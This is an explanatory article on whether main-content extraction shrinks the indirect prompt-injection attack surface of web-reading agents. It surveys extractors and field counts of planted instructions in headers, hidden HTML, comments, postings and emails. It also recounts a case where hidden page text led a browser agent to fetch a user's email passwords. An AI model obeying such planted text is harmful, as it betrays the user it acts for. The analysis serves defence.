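# Does Main-Content Extraction Shrink the Attack Surface of Web-Reading Agents?

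## What does a web-reading agent take in, and how does an injection reach it?

A web-reading agent is a system in which a language model fetches web pages and uses their content to answer a question or act for its user. Examples include chatbots with a search function, programs that watch a shop's listings for changes, and browsers that book flights on request. Many of these agents shorten a page before the model receives it. A common method is main-content extraction, in which a program keeps the part people visit the page for, such as the body of an article, and discards the boilerplate around it (menus, adverts, related links and footers).

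The usual reason for this step is cost, since vendors charge for model input by the token, a fragment of a word. But extraction may also affect security. Attackers can plant instructions in a web page to try to divert a model from its user's task, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection ("injection" for short). The planted text is the payload, and the part of the page or response that holds it, such as a paragraph, footer or code comment, is the carrier. An extractor that removes the carrier also removes the payload. How much protection that gives depends on what else reaches the model from the server and who wrote it.

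### From the server to the model

Suppose a hiking club announces on its website that a footbridge has closed. The page has a menu, two paragraphs of news, a sponsored box for a boot shop, reader comments and a footer.

When an agent requests this page, the club's server sends back an HTTP response in two parts. The headers come first. They are short labelled lines that give the receiving software the content's type, date and so on. Browsers do not display them on the page, but whoever runs the server can add header fields with any name and content. Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for planted instructions and found many in such custom fields. The body follows the headers. For most pages it is HTML, which contains the page's text and the tags that mark headings, links and sections.

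A browser turns this HTML into a visible page in steps. It parses the tags into the DOM, a tree of elements. It runs the page's scripts, which may add, change or delete parts of that tree. It applies style rules, which set the size, colour and position of each element and can hide it, and then it paints the result. Text can exist at one stage and be missing at another. A developer's comment in the HTML never shows on the screen, while the hikers' comments may be missing from the HTML because a script loads them later.

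What a tool takes in therefore depends on whether it runs a browser. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Web fetch tool*, the tool that its Claude models use to read web addresses does not support pages that JavaScript builds as they load. In one informal test, *Key Findings for Claude’s Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted*, the tool returned only a title, a preview notice and a dropdown menu's placeholder from a long programming tutorial. ToolRegistry Hub's *web fetch tool* fetches the HTML once, runs two extraction programs on it and takes the better result. If that yields too little text, it can load the page in a headless browser and extract again. The first pass would miss an instruction that a script inserts after the HTML is fetched, but the browser pass would include it.

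The model can receive a page in several forms. The fullest is the raw response, including its headers. HTML alone lacks the headers but keeps the tags, scripts, developer comments and attributes (the settings inside a tag, such as the description of an image). Both are long. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) shows a single text field from an online form that takes up more than 100 lines of HTML. When Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarize pages, 25.8% of the runs on raw responses and 20.3% of those on HTML ended in errors because the input overflowed the context window, the maximum length a model can process. On plain text, 0.7% of runs ended in errors.

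Stripping all the tags from a page leaves plain text, while converting it to Markdown keeps the headings, lists and links in a light notation. *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025) reports that in October 2025 Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, converted HTML to Markdown with a library called Turndown and cut the result off at 100 KB. Neither conversion picks out the article, so the text also includes the menu and footer, which can be longer than everything else on the page. In the *Key Findings* test, Claude estimated that the text from a documentation page's HTML ran to about 14,000 characters, against some 5,000 for a Markdown version without the navigation. With a cap of 5,000 tokens, the text broke off before the body of the tutorial. These are a model's own estimates from a handful of pages, but they show why extraction is appealing.

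The remaining two forms need a browser, and some agents use both. The first is the accessibility tree, a simplified tree of roles, names and text that browsers build for screen readers. Vardanyan's 100-line form field shrinks to two entries in it. *Snapshots*, a page in the manual for the browser-automation tool Playwright, shows the format, which has roughly one line for each heading, text box or link, with a reference that the model can use to click or type there. The tree's quality depends on the site's markup, and Vardanyan reports unlabelled buttons and help text far from the field it explains. The second form is the screenshot, which shows layout and charts and leaves out any carrier that the browser does not paint. However, it uses more tokens, and models often miss small targets such as the cells of a calendar.

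### Instructions and data in one stream

Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands where a program expects data, such as a name. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats the input as a command.

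A language model offers no such guarantee. It predicts the next token from a single sequence, and nothing in that process strictly separates instructions from data. In David C's example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and the model may follow an instruction that a candidate has hidden in one. Developers can mark the untrusted part of the input or train the model to put their own instructions first. David C thinks such measures lower the risk but doubts that anyone will eliminate it.

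*Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* describes how Claude Code's page reader put a page's text and the instructions for handling it in one message to a small model. The page's text came first, between two dashed lines, followed by the question and some rules for the answer. Only the dashes separated the page from the instructions, and the model had no system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer normally supplies. By default, Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, similarly has a separate "analyst" model read the page and answer a question about it, so the full page never enters the main agent's context. This keeps most of an attacker's text away from the agent that has the tools. However, the model reading the page is still exposed, and if it repeats a planted instruction in its answer, that instruction reaches the main agent.

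### Who can write on the page

The site owner controls everything the server sends, including the headers, the markup and the article. An owner can also serve one version of a page to agents and another to people. Khodayari and colleagues warn that their crawl would not have caught this. Some owners plant instructions without criminal intent, to stop automated programs from copying their content or to find out whether a visitor is a bot.

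A contributor, who posts a comment, review, job advert or marketplace listing, controls far less of the page and can write only in the slot that the site provides. An advertiser or other embedded third party supplies material that the page loads from elsewhere, often inside an iframe, which shows a separate document within the page.

In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) count content as untrusted if the page's owner cannot vouch for it. They assume the owner is honest, reasoning that an outright malicious site is unsafe to visit anyway. By this rule, the hiking club's menu is trustworthy but its readers' comments are not.

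Main-content extraction separates a page's main content from the rest, regardless of who wrote each part. On the club's page, the comments are below the news, and an extractor will often drop them. But on a forum the comments are the main content, as is the seller's listing on a marketplace, so the extractor discards the operator's harmless menu and keeps the stranger's text in full. Extraction helps even less against a hostile owner, who can write the payload into the article.

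Whether an embedded advert reaches the model depends on the form in which the agent receives the page. A tool that fetches only the club's HTML gets an iframe's address but not its contents, while Playwright's snapshots include the elements inside frames. Nikolić and colleagues report that Google's Chrome withholds from its agent's model any iframe whose origin is unrelated to the user's task. But an advertiser's script that runs directly in the page can usually rewrite any part of the DOM, including the article.

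### Reading agents and acting agents

A reading agent only takes information from pages, while an acting agent also clicks, types or submits forms on them. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik, 2025) describes an acting agent as working in a loop. The agent observes the page, chooses a next step, carries it out and receives the changed page, repeating this until the task is finished. Each pass through the loop can bring in more text from strangers.

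The two kinds also differ in what an attacker gains. An injection that works on a reading agent typically corrupts its answer, for instance by promoting a product or suppressing a fact. For a system that can call tools, David C says the worst case is anything an attacker could do with direct access to those tools.

The boundary between reading agents and acting agents is less clear than it looks. Anthropic warns that even its fetch tool can leak data when Claude handles sensitive material alongside untrusted pages, so Claude may fetch only addresses that the user gave or that earlier results contained. Whether an agent only reads depends on the tools the model can use, however harmless the user's request. Vardanyan recounts a demonstration by the security team at Brave, a browser that competes with Perplexity's AI browser, Comet. The user asked Comet only to summarize a page, but text hidden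 in the page caused it to fetch one-time passwords from the user's email. Extraction is also less practical for acting agents, because they need many of the buttons and menus that an extractor would discard.

### Flattening, sanitization and extraction

Developers clean pages in three ways, which are easy to confuse partly because a single function call may do more than one of them. Flattening converts HTML to plain text without separating the article from the menus. Sanitization removes hidden elements and risky attributes but keeps visible text, wherever it appears on the page. Main-content extraction selects passages by their role on the page, which the program guesses from clues such as tag names and the density of text and links.

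Suppose an attacker could write anywhere on the hiking club's page, including a line of white text on a white background inside the news. The table shows what typically happens to each piece of text.

| Where the text sits | Flattening | Sanitization | Main-content extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response header | gone | gone | gone |
| Developer's comment in the HTML | usually gone | gone | gone |
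| Menu or footer | kept | kept | gone |
| Sponsored box | kept | kept | usually gone |
| Reader's comment | kept | kept | often gone |
| White-on-white line in the news | kept | gone | depends on the extractor |
| Visible sentence in the news | kept | kept | kept |

The headers disappear in every column because all three operations start from the response body. None of them removes a visible sentence in the article.

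Khodayari and colleagues produced their plain text with BeautifulSoup, a library that parses HTML and can strip its tags. That is flattening, so their plain-text results do not measure the effect of main-content extraction. Many extractors also return plain text, however, and so combine both effects. Selecting passages removes some payloads, while stripping tags removes signs, such as a style rule that hides a line, that might have helped a model recognize a surviving payload as suspect.

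### Two meanings of "attack surface"

The standard definition of *attack surface*, from the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter the system, affect it or take data out. Mudryi and colleagues apply the term to a whole browsing agent, including the software that drives the browser. For page text alone, the attack surface in this first sense is the set of places from which an attacker's words can reach the model. Extraction shrinks this set almost by definition, because text in the menu and the footer no longer reaches the model.

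People also use "attack surface" to mean the chance that an attack succeeds. Khodayari and colleagues use it this way when they write that simpler representations of a page "reopen the attack surface" for weaker models. Plain text has a smaller attack surface in the first sense, because it leaves out the headers and developer comments that can carry an injection in a raw response. But the models in their tests obeyed planted instructions more often on plain text.

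The second sense can be put into a formula. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of all attempted injections that achieve their aim. For each carrier *c*, let *p* be the share of all payloads that attackers place there, *s* the survival rate (the share of those payloads still present after the filter has run) and *k* the compliance rate (the share that the model obeys among those that reach it). Then

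$$\text{ASR} = \sum_{c} p_c \times s_c \times k_c$$

The formula counts an injection as successful once the model obeys it. If the agent can take actions, a blocked tool or a request for the user's approval may still stop the action, which would make the true success rate lower.

An example with invented numbers shows how the factors work against each other. Attackers plant 100 payloads, 80 in boilerplate and 20 in main content. The extractor lets through 5% of the boilerplate payloads and 95% of the main-content payloads, so 23 remain (4 + 19). The model follows 2% of the planted instructions it reads.

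| Invented case | Payloads that reach the model | Compliance rate | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extraction | 100 | 2% | 2.0 |
| Extraction, attackers stay put | 23 | 2% | 0.46 |
| Extraction, all attackers move into the main content | 95 | 2% | 1.9 |
| The same, and plain text doubles compliance | 95 | 4% | 3.8 |

In the second row, extraction prevents 77% of the successes. That gain depends on where the attackers put their payloads, because for every ten moved from the boilerplate into the main content, nine more survive extraction. It also depends on the compliance rate staying the same. If the payloads stay where they are, compliance would have to rise more than fourfold before extraction did more harm than good, but if they all move into the main content, it would only have to rise from 2% to 2.11%.

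## How does an extractor decide what the main content is?

Which payloads an extractor removes depends on how it tells an article from its surroundings. Most extractors cut a page into blocks of text, measure a few properties of each block and keep the blocks that resemble an article. The developers of these extractors mostly wanted cleaner search results, text collections for linguists or, more recently, training data for language models. A wrongly kept footer does little harm in those settings.

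### Word counts and link density

Boilerpipe is a family of extractors whose rules come from labelled examples. *Boilerplate Detection using Shallow Text Features* (Kohlschütter, Fankhauser and Nejdl, 2010) derived those rules from 621 news articles from 408 websites. Seven people marked the headlines, article text, captions and comments, and the rest counted as boilerplate. Boilerplate made up 79% of the text blocks but only 35% of the words, because most boilerplate blocks are very short.

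A block in this scheme is a stretch of text with no tags inside it except link tags. Its link density is

$$\text{link density} = \frac{\text{words inside links}}{\text{all words in the block}}$$

The team measured 67 features of each block and its neighbours, such as average word length, and had a program build a decision tree from them. They then pruned the tree. With little loss of accuracy, it came down to the number of words and the link density of the block and the blocks next to it. The pruned tree works like this:

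1. If more than a third of a block's words are in links, the block is boilerplate.
2. If the block passes that test and the previous block is at most 56% links, the block is content when it has more than 16 words. A shorter block is still content if the next block has more than 15 words or the previous one has more than 4.
3. If the previous block is more than 56% links, the block needs more than 40 words to count as content, unless the next block has more than 17.

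Suppose the hiking club's page had only four blocks, with the invented word counts below.

| Block, in page order | Words | Words in links | Link density | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menu | 8 | 8 | 1.00 | boilerplate | more than a third linked |
| News paragraph | 62 | 3 | 0.05 | content | follows the menu, but has more than 40 words |
| Reader's comment | 22 | 0 | 0.00 | content | more than 16 words, after a block with few links |
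| Footer notice | 12 | 5 | 0.42 | boilerplate | more than a third linked |

The comment gets through along with the news. Kohlschütter and colleagues intended this, since they treated comments as main content when they trained the tree. They also built a stricter version for news sites, which deletes everything below a block that consists only of one of 11 phrases, such as "User comments:".

A small edit can reverse the tree's decision. If the club removed the links from its footer notice but kept the 12 words, the notice's link density would fall to zero. The tree would then class the notice as content because the comment before it has more than four words, even though the notice is short and nothing follows it.

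This crude method works because people write navigation text and articles differently. Menus and buttons use fragments like "Contact us", which visitors understand without explanation, while articles need sentences. When Kohlschütter and colleagues fitted a statistical model to their blocks, the short kind averaged about 2.5 words and the long kind about 23. A planted instruction usually needs at least a full sentence, so its length is closer to that of article text than menu text.

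### Function words

Jan Pomikálek's jusText (2011), a tool for building text collections, also counts stopwords, which are common function words such as "the", "of" and "is". Prose contains far more of them than lists of links or product names do.

jusText first judges each block by itself. NVIDIA's *stages.text.download.html_extractors.justext*, documentation for software that prepares training data, gives the default thresholds. A block with more than 20% of its text in links is "bad". A block under 70 characters is also bad if it contains any link, and otherwise jusText labels it "short" and postpones the decision. Among longer blocks, those with less than 30% stopwords are bad, those with more than 32% stopwords and more than 200 characters are "good", and the rest are "near-good".

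The second stage classifies the undecided blocks by looking at their neighbours. Docs.rs' *justext 0.1.1*, which documents a Rust version, describes four passes that promote or demote the short and near-good blocks. The reasoning is that articles and boilerplate both come in clusters, so a short line between two good paragraphs probably belongs to the article.

On the hiking club's page, jusText would classify the news paragraph as good immediately. The reader's comment, at perhaps 120 characters, would start as near-good. jusText would keep it because the news paragraph is good, and a near-good block is rejected only if the nearest decided blocks on both sides are bad. The footer notice would be rejected even without its links if it consisted of names and a charity number, which contain few stopwords. A full sentence in the same place would be much more likely to be kept.

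Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* that the stopword test also removes whole pages with no recognizable language, which Trafilatura and Resiliparse do not do at this stage. For an agent, this would filter out some payloads that consist of code or scrambled characters, but not payloads in fluent English.

### Scores for containers

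Readability, the library behind Firefox's reader view, looks for the element that contains the article. It first removes elements whose class or id includes a word that suggests boilerplate, such as "sidebar", "comment" or "footer". Classes and ids are names that developers give to elements so that style rules and scripts can find them.

Next, Readability scores the remaining paragraphs. According to WebCrawlerAPI's *Mozilla Readability Algorithm (Readability.js) explanation*, it gives very short text no points, adds points for commas because they suggest sentences, and adds a small, capped bonus for length. Each paragraph's score also counts towards the elements around it, so an element with many good paragraphs gets a high total. A promising class name raises that total, and a high share of linked text lowers it. The element with the highest score becomes the article.

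Some articles are split across several neighbouring elements, with adverts in between, so Readability also includes neighbours that look similar to the top-scoring element. WebCrawlerAPI's *How dom_smoozie Rust Mozilla Readability alternative works* describes a Rust version of the algorithm in which a neighbour must score at least 10 or a fifth of the top score, whichever is higher. An unscored paragraph can also qualify if it is long enough, reads like a sentence and has few links.

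A planted sentence thus benefits from the text around it. jusText judges each block by its own properties or those of its neighbours. Readability usually keeps a sentence inside the element it selects because the rest of that element scored well, although a final cleanup removes some items, such as small blocks of sharing buttons. If the result is too short, Readability retries with a less aggressive cleanup, which can bring back elements it removed the first time.

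### Rules with fallbacks, and rules for speed

Trafilatura combines several of these methods. The source code of Trafilatura shows the order of the steps:

1. It removes elements that rarely hold content, takes out the comment section and saves it separately.
2. It applies its own rules to find the article, using tags, class names, text length and link density.
3. It compares the result with what a version of Readability and jusText would extract, and can switch to one of those.
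4. If the text is still too short, it goes back to the page as it was before the cleaning and applies a simpler method.

According to Trafilatura's *Python usage*, the simpler method looks for paragraphs or for text in the page's JSON metadata, which is structured data that search engines read but visitors don't see. Trafilatura also makes its copy of jusText in step 3 more lenient than the original by lowering the upper stopword threshold from 32% to 20% and raising the limit on linked text from 20% to 25%.

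The fallbacks are meant to recover articles from pages with unusual layouts. They also give a payload more than one chance to be extracted, since text that fails the first set of rules may pass the next. A developer who cares more about clean output can choose a "precision" preset, which skips the last step and discards more sections full of links.

Resiliparse is designed for speed, and applies simple tag rules and text patterns in compiled code. According to Resiliparse, these remove navigation, sidebars, footers, some adverts and whatever invisible elements it can detect without rendering the page. But they do so only if the developer turns on the "main_content" option, which is off by default according to *HTML2Text*, the function's reference. A developer who calls the function without setting that option gets flattened text rather than the main content. NVIDIA's *stages.text.download.html_extractors.resiliparse*,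 a module for preparing training data, turns the option on.

The choice of extractor can make a large difference. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, ran Resiliparse, Trafilatura and jusText on the same web crawl and applied the same quality filters to each output. Only 39% of the pages that survived did so with more than one extractor. The experiment counted pages after filtering, so it does not measure how many individual passages the extractors disagree on. Still, a survival rate measured with one extractor may not hold for another.

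### What the tools keep by default

Three kinds of text particularly interest attackers: reader comments, which strangers write, and image descriptions and metadata, which the site supplies but visitors rarely see. The table shows what happens to each under the default settings.

| Tool | Reader comments | Image descriptions | Page metadata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boilerpipe, basic version | kept if long enough | dropped | dropped |
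| jusText | kept if they read like prose | dropped | dropped |
| Readability | usually dropped, by class name | kept in its HTML output | returned in separate fields |
| Trafilatura | kept, after the article | dropped | dropped |
| Resiliparse | kept with all other visible text | dropped | dropped |

Only Readability usually removes the comments on the hiking club's page. Trafilatura extracts comment sections on purpose, so a developer has to switch this off. Even then, its main routine deletes the comment section only if the developer has also chosen the precision preset. Otherwise, later rules have to recognize the comments as boilerplate, and they may miss long comments, which can look much like an article.

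Whether an extractor keeps image descriptions depends on its settings and sometimes on its version. The Resiliparse reference lists them as off by default, but the output of an example in its manual includes one without enabling the option, so it is safer for developers to set it explicitly. Trafilatura has an option that keeps images along with their descriptions and titles. Readability keeps images in the HTML it returns, and converting that HTML to Markdown normally turns their descriptions into text.

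Developers often turn on metadata to get a page's title and date. In Trafilatura, this adds a header of up to a dozen fields above the article, including the site's own description of the page, its categories and its tags. The site owner can put any text in these fields, and the agent receives it before the article.

### Language models that label blocks

Newer extractors replace the hand-written rules with a small language model. Two of them, Dripper (Liu, Peng and colleagues, *Dripper*, 2025) and MinerU-HTML (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, *AICC*, 2025), come from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and work in nearly the same way. Both use a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

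The software first makes a simplified copy of the page by deleting scripts, style rules, elements tagged as headers or asides, and every attribute except the class and id. It then splits the page wherever a browser would start a new line, keeping most tables and lists whole, and numbers the blocks. In Dripper, this cuts the average input from 44,590 tokens to 6,960. The model labels each block in the simplified copy "main" or "other", and the software collects the "main" blocks from a fuller copy of the page.

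Using two copies saves money, but it means the model can approve text it hasn't read. Ma and colleagues shorten long blocks before the model reads them, for example by cutting a paragraph to its first 200 characters. They found that the shortened text is enough to classify a block correctly. But if the model approves a block, the full block goes into the output, so a payload near the end of a long paragraph would pass unexamined.

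For very large collections, MinerU-HTML groups pages that share a template, runs the model on one page from each group, and turns the model's labels into rules for the others. Ma and colleagues calculate that only 0.4% of the 300 billion pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, would need the model. On the remaining pages, fixed rules keep or remove each element based on its position, regardless of its text.

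*An Index-based Approach for Efficient and Effective Web Content Extraction* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents IndexLM, an extraction model designed for web agents. IndexLM receives the page's title and numbered blocks, and outputs only block positions, such as 3 to 5. It picks the blocks relevant to the agent's question, or the main content if the agent doesn't supply one.

Two of IndexLM's cleaning steps matter for security. The software removes link tags but keeps their text, so the model has to recognize a menu from its wording and its place on the page. It also extracts text from scripts, where some sites store their articles, and adds it after the other content. This recovers articles that most extractors would lose, but it can also let in injected text that they would have discarded with the scripts.

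### Selecting text and generating text

All the extractors described so far select text from the page. They may change the formatting, but they don't add words. Dripper and MinerU-HTML enforce this by blocking every output except the two labels at each decision, so the model cannot write a sentence. IndexLM outputs numbers, which the software uses to look up the original blocks.

Other extractors generate text. ReaderLM-v2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, treats extraction as translation from HTML to Markdown. It takes in the full page and writes out the article word by word. Liu and colleagues report that on long pages it often repeats itself or leaves stray HTML tags, and they warn that generative models can invent content. The page readers in Claude Code and Strands Agents also generate text, but they produce an answer rather than a full copy of the article.

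The distinction between selecting and generating text matters if a payload influences the extracting model. A selecting model could be led to drop the article or keep a sponsored box, which may be enough for an attacker because the box can hold a second instruction for the main agent. But that instruction must already be on the page, where a scanner could find it. A generating model could write something that appears nowhere on the page, such as a false summary or a new instruction.

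An extractor that generates text may have an advantage over one that selects blocks, because it may shorten a payload, rephrase it as a report of what the page contains, or leave it out. A selecting extractor passes on the payload word for word if it keeps the block containing it. But no rule guarantees that a generating extractor will change or omit the payload, and a model that copies the article faithfully will also copy any payload in it. Ma and colleagues guarantee that their output is a faithful subset of the page, which prevents invented text but still allows hostile text that was already on the page.

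### What the measurements leave out

Kohlschütter and colleagues wanted a classifier that works on any subject, so they ignored what a text is about and looked only at the role each block plays on the page. The other rule-based extractors share this approach, measuring length, punctuation, common words, links, tags and class names. None of these features records who wrote a passage or whether it gives an instruction.

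Extractors that use language models process at least some of the words on a page, so they could in principle detect an instruction, but they are not trained to. Dripper was trained on almost a million pages on which a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, had separated main content from everything else. By that standard, an instruction to an AI agent in the middle of an article counts as main content.

The site's owner can set all of these features, and so can an advertiser whose script runs directly in the page. A commenter chooses only the words and the length, while the site's template supplies the tags and class names. Boilerpipe and jusText rely mostly on words and length, so the commenter can largely determine whether the comment stays in the extracted text. With Readability, the template matters more. It will usually remove a comment in an element with "comment" in its class name, but may keep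 the same text in an element with a neutral name.

In that case, the agent's protection depends on how a web developer named the parts of the page. Liu and colleagues note that sites use descriptive tags such as "article" inconsistently, and Kohlschütter and colleagues observed in 2010 that a page can consist entirely of generic "div" tags. An honest site can therefore expose its visitors' agents to a stranger's comment because its markup doesn't label the text as a comment.

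## Where do the injections found on real pages sit?

An extractor that discards menus and footers protects an agent only if attackers put their injections there. Since 2025 several groups have searched real pages for injections, and their results differ widely, partly because they searched different parts of the web. In the largest public count, most injections are in parts of the server's response that never appear on the screen, but in a collection from pages a browser agent opened for its users, most are in ordinary text.

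### A phrase search of 1.2 billion addresses

Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, covering 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (the server names in those addresses). They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as commands to disregard earlier instructions. They took the first phrases from research papers and published attacks, and generated the rest by swapping in other verbs, targets and identities. They also added 3,346 matching snapshots from Censys and Shodan, which scan IP addresses and so find some servers that no website links to.

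The search produced 31,206 matches. About half were harmless, because tutorials, code samples and articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases. Two reviewers sorted the matches, first in groups and then one by one, and confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

The reviewers accepted every match in an HTTP header without examining it, reasoning that such phrases almost never appear there by chance. That is plausible, but as trackr.live's *Half the Validated Prompt Injections Rode in HTTP Headers* (2026) points out, the largest group of injections was therefore checked the least.

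Injections are rare on the open web. In the Common Crawl part, the team confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. At that rate, an agent that opened 20,000 random pages a day would reach an affected page about once a week.

Khodayari and colleagues call their total a lower bound. A phrase search misses disguised wording, text in most languages other than English, and text inside images. Common Crawl also has few pages that require a login. The team found that 99% of the injections were attempts to replace the model's task outright, but many of the search phrases were commands of that kind, so the search had little chance of finding subtler injections.

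### Most injections never appear on the page

The team recorded the carrier of each injection.

| Carrier | Injections | Share | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP headers | 7,887 | 51.3% | 1,648 |
| HTML elements (text and attributes) | 4,608 | 29.9% | 330 |
| Structured data | 1,996 | 13.0% | 76 |
| Comments in the code | 675 | 4.4% | 48 |
| Page metadata | 221 | 1.4% | 68 |

Nearly all the header injections are in custom fields such as X-AI and X-LLM. Most of the structured data is JSON-LD, a format sites use to describe their pages to search engines. The metadata includes page titles and the descriptions that messaging apps show as link previews.

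The total also includes 284 injections in separate files that sites publish for machines, such as sitemaps. Common Crawl checked another such file, llms.txt, in which sites address AI systems directly. According to Search Engine Journal, injections were rare there, and only ten files met the strictest test.

These figures count pieces of text, and one person can add thousands of them by editing a site's template. 54 wordings account for 95% of all the injections. The X-LLM field appears on 1,017 hosts, and an instruction to repeat a fixed string appears on 1,018. These are probably the same injections, copied from one server configuration, and they would account for half of all the affected hosts. A single site supplied 1,262 injections, 8% of the total, all with the same wording. If that site's owner deleted them, the shares in the table would shift noticeably.

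The two scanning services also push up the share of injections found in headers, as trackr.live points out. The share for Common Crawl alone can be estimated, although trackr.live concludes that the published figures don't allow it. Khodayari and colleagues report that 5,408 of the Common Crawl injections were in headers and came from the site's operator. If operators set all the headers, headers hold 45% of the injections in Common Crawl and 75% in the scanners' results. HTML elements would then hold between 31% and 38% of the Common Crawl injections, compared with 30% overall.

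### What counts as the baseline?

The four carriers other than HTML elements hold 10,779 injections, or 70% of the total. Flattening alone drops almost all of them, so selecting the main content can add protection only against the other 30%.

Even 30% is slightly too high, because some of the payloads in HTML elements are in attributes, such as image descriptions, which flattening usually drops too. But on some pages, Trafilatura's fallback to JSON metadata and IndexLM's use of text from scripts could bring back part of the 70%.

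How much extraction helps therefore depends on what the agent would otherwise have received. Suppose an extractor removed half of the injections in HTML elements and all of those in the other carriers. The one-half is invented, but the other counts are real, assuming plain text keeps every injection in the HTML elements.

| What the agent would otherwise receive | Injections before | Injections after | Reduction |
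|---|---|---|---|
| Raw response, with headers | 15,387 | 2,304 | 85% |
| HTML | 7,500 | 2,304 | 69% |
| Plain text | 4,608 | 2,304 | 50% |

The extractor does the same work in every row, yet its apparent benefit ranges from 50% to 85%.

The first row is the wrong comparison for many agents. A planted header matters only if the software that fetches the page passes headers to the model, as trackr.live notes. Claude Code's page reader and ToolRegistry Hub's fetch tool both convert the HTML, so text in the headers would not have reached the model. For a developer who already flattens pages, the useful comparison is between flattened and extracted text. That comparison requires knowing where on the page the remaining 4,608 injections were, which the count by carrier doesn't show.

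### Who placed them, and who could see them

In the Common Crawl part, Khodayari and colleagues sorted the injections by who supplied the content.

| Source of the content | Injections | Share | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 | 80.6% | 179 |
| Third parties whose postings the site hosts, such as job adverts | 2,124 | 17.6% | 25 |
| Users, for example in comments | 220 | 1.8% | 81 |

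The operator's share may include instructions inserted by a hacker or a faulty plugin because, as trackr.live points out, the label records where the text was and not who wrote it.

Most of these operators do not seem to be targeting the agent's user. Across all the sources, 58% of the injections were meant to make a model produce garbage or otherwise disrupt it, 27% to protect content or personal data, and 20% to expose bots (an injection can have several purposes). About 10% promote a product, page or person. Only 13 of the 15,387 were meant to extract secrets.

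Injections that outsiders place on an honest site test extraction better than those placed by a site's operator, who can put a payload anywhere. Of the 2,344 injections by outsiders, 91% were in hosted postings such as job adverts and marketplace listings, which an extractor will usually keep as main content. Only 220 were in comments, which some extractors remove.

In January 2026 the team opened the pages that had injections in HTML elements to see which injections a visitor could read. By then 1,583 of the 4,608 injections had disappeared and 86 were on pages that would not load. Of the remaining 2,939, the team classed 2,703 as hidden and 236 as visible.

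The most common way of hiding text was low contrast with the background (2,397 cases), followed by covering it with another element (1,860), placing it outside the visible area (1,802) and shrinking the letters (1,358). Many payloads combined several of these methods. The contrast test flagged any text with a contrast ratio below 4.5, the usual minimum in accessibility guidelines. People with good eyesight can often read text somewhat below that ratio, so some of the injections counted as hidden may be readable.

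Of the 236 visible injections, 69% were at the top left of the page, and another 13.6% were on the left side of the body. Sidebars and footers, which extractors remove most reliably, held at most 1.3%, or about three injections. The top left is harder to interpret because a site may put its logo, its menu or the article's headline there. An extractor would normally drop a menu but keep a headline.

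### Injections that a browser agent came across

Common Crawl's software visits pages without logging in and without a task. For *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead collected injections from pages that a deployed browser agent read between 1 September 2025 and 21 September 2026. Their data includes emails and shared documents, which a public crawl would rarely reach. Several of the researchers work at Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser.

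They built the dataset in several steps:

1. A classifier in the agent flagged about 603,000 pages as possible attacks. The team added up to 3,000 pages a day that matched one of 25 text patterns, for a total of 1.15 million pages.
2. After removing duplicates, they had three language models judge each page twice. They kept a page if at least four of the six votes found an instruction meant to divert an agent from its task. Only 58,036 pages, or 5.3%, passed.
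3. Another model rewrote the text around each injection to protect people's privacy, while the injection itself stayed the same.
4. The team produced every page as HTML, Markdown, an accessibility tree and a screenshot, and checked that the injection appeared in all four.

The finished set has 32,187 injections from real pages and 6,488 from BrowseSafe, an older collection of synthetic attacks. The appendix sorts all 38,675 into 18 placements, some of which the table combines.

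| Placement | Injections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph in the page's text | 11,105 | 28.7% |
| Block of user-generated content | 9,960 | 25.8% |
| Body of a shared document | 8,432 | 21.8% |
| Body of an email or message | 3,654 | 9.4% |
| Material on a code-hosting site | 1,650 | 4.3% |
| Seven hidden or machine-readable placements | 3,254 | 8.4% |
| Footer | 211 | 0.5% |
| Five others, such as table cells and list items | 409 | 1.1% |

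The first five placements hold 90% of the injections. The published totals combine real and synthetic injections, but these placements would hold 88% of the real ones even if they held every synthetic one. This is nearly the reverse of the Common Crawl result. An extractor that works as intended would keep most of the paragraphs, documents and messages, and many of the user-generated blocks, such as forum posts. Removing footers would remove one injection in 180.

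However, the fourth step favours visible text. A screenshot cannot show a code comment, and none of the four forms includes the HTTP headers. When an injection was missing from one of the forms, Chen and colleagues moved it to another part of the page and tried again, and after three failures they dropped it. This step cut the number of real pages from 48,092 to 33,561, though perhaps not only for this reason, because each page's clean copy also had to pass as harmless. The dataset therefore cannot show how many injections a conversion removes, since the team had already moved or discarded the ones that a conversion would have lost. Some placement labels may also describe where an injection was before the team moved it, because the counts include 246 HTML comments, which could not have appeared in a screenshot.

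Some harmless text may also have passed the votes in the second step. People store prompts for their own chatbots in shared documents and code repositories, and a prompt that assigns a model a new role can look like an attack. Role manipulation is the most common attack type in the dataset, with 9,672 cases, and some of these may be harmless prompts of this kind.

Despite these problems, the dataset has one clear advantage over the Common Crawl count because it consists of pages that an agent actually opened for someone. Emails and shared documents make up about a fifth of the dataset. A count of injections on public websites is a poor measure of the risk to an agent that handles its user's mail.

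### What security companies have seen

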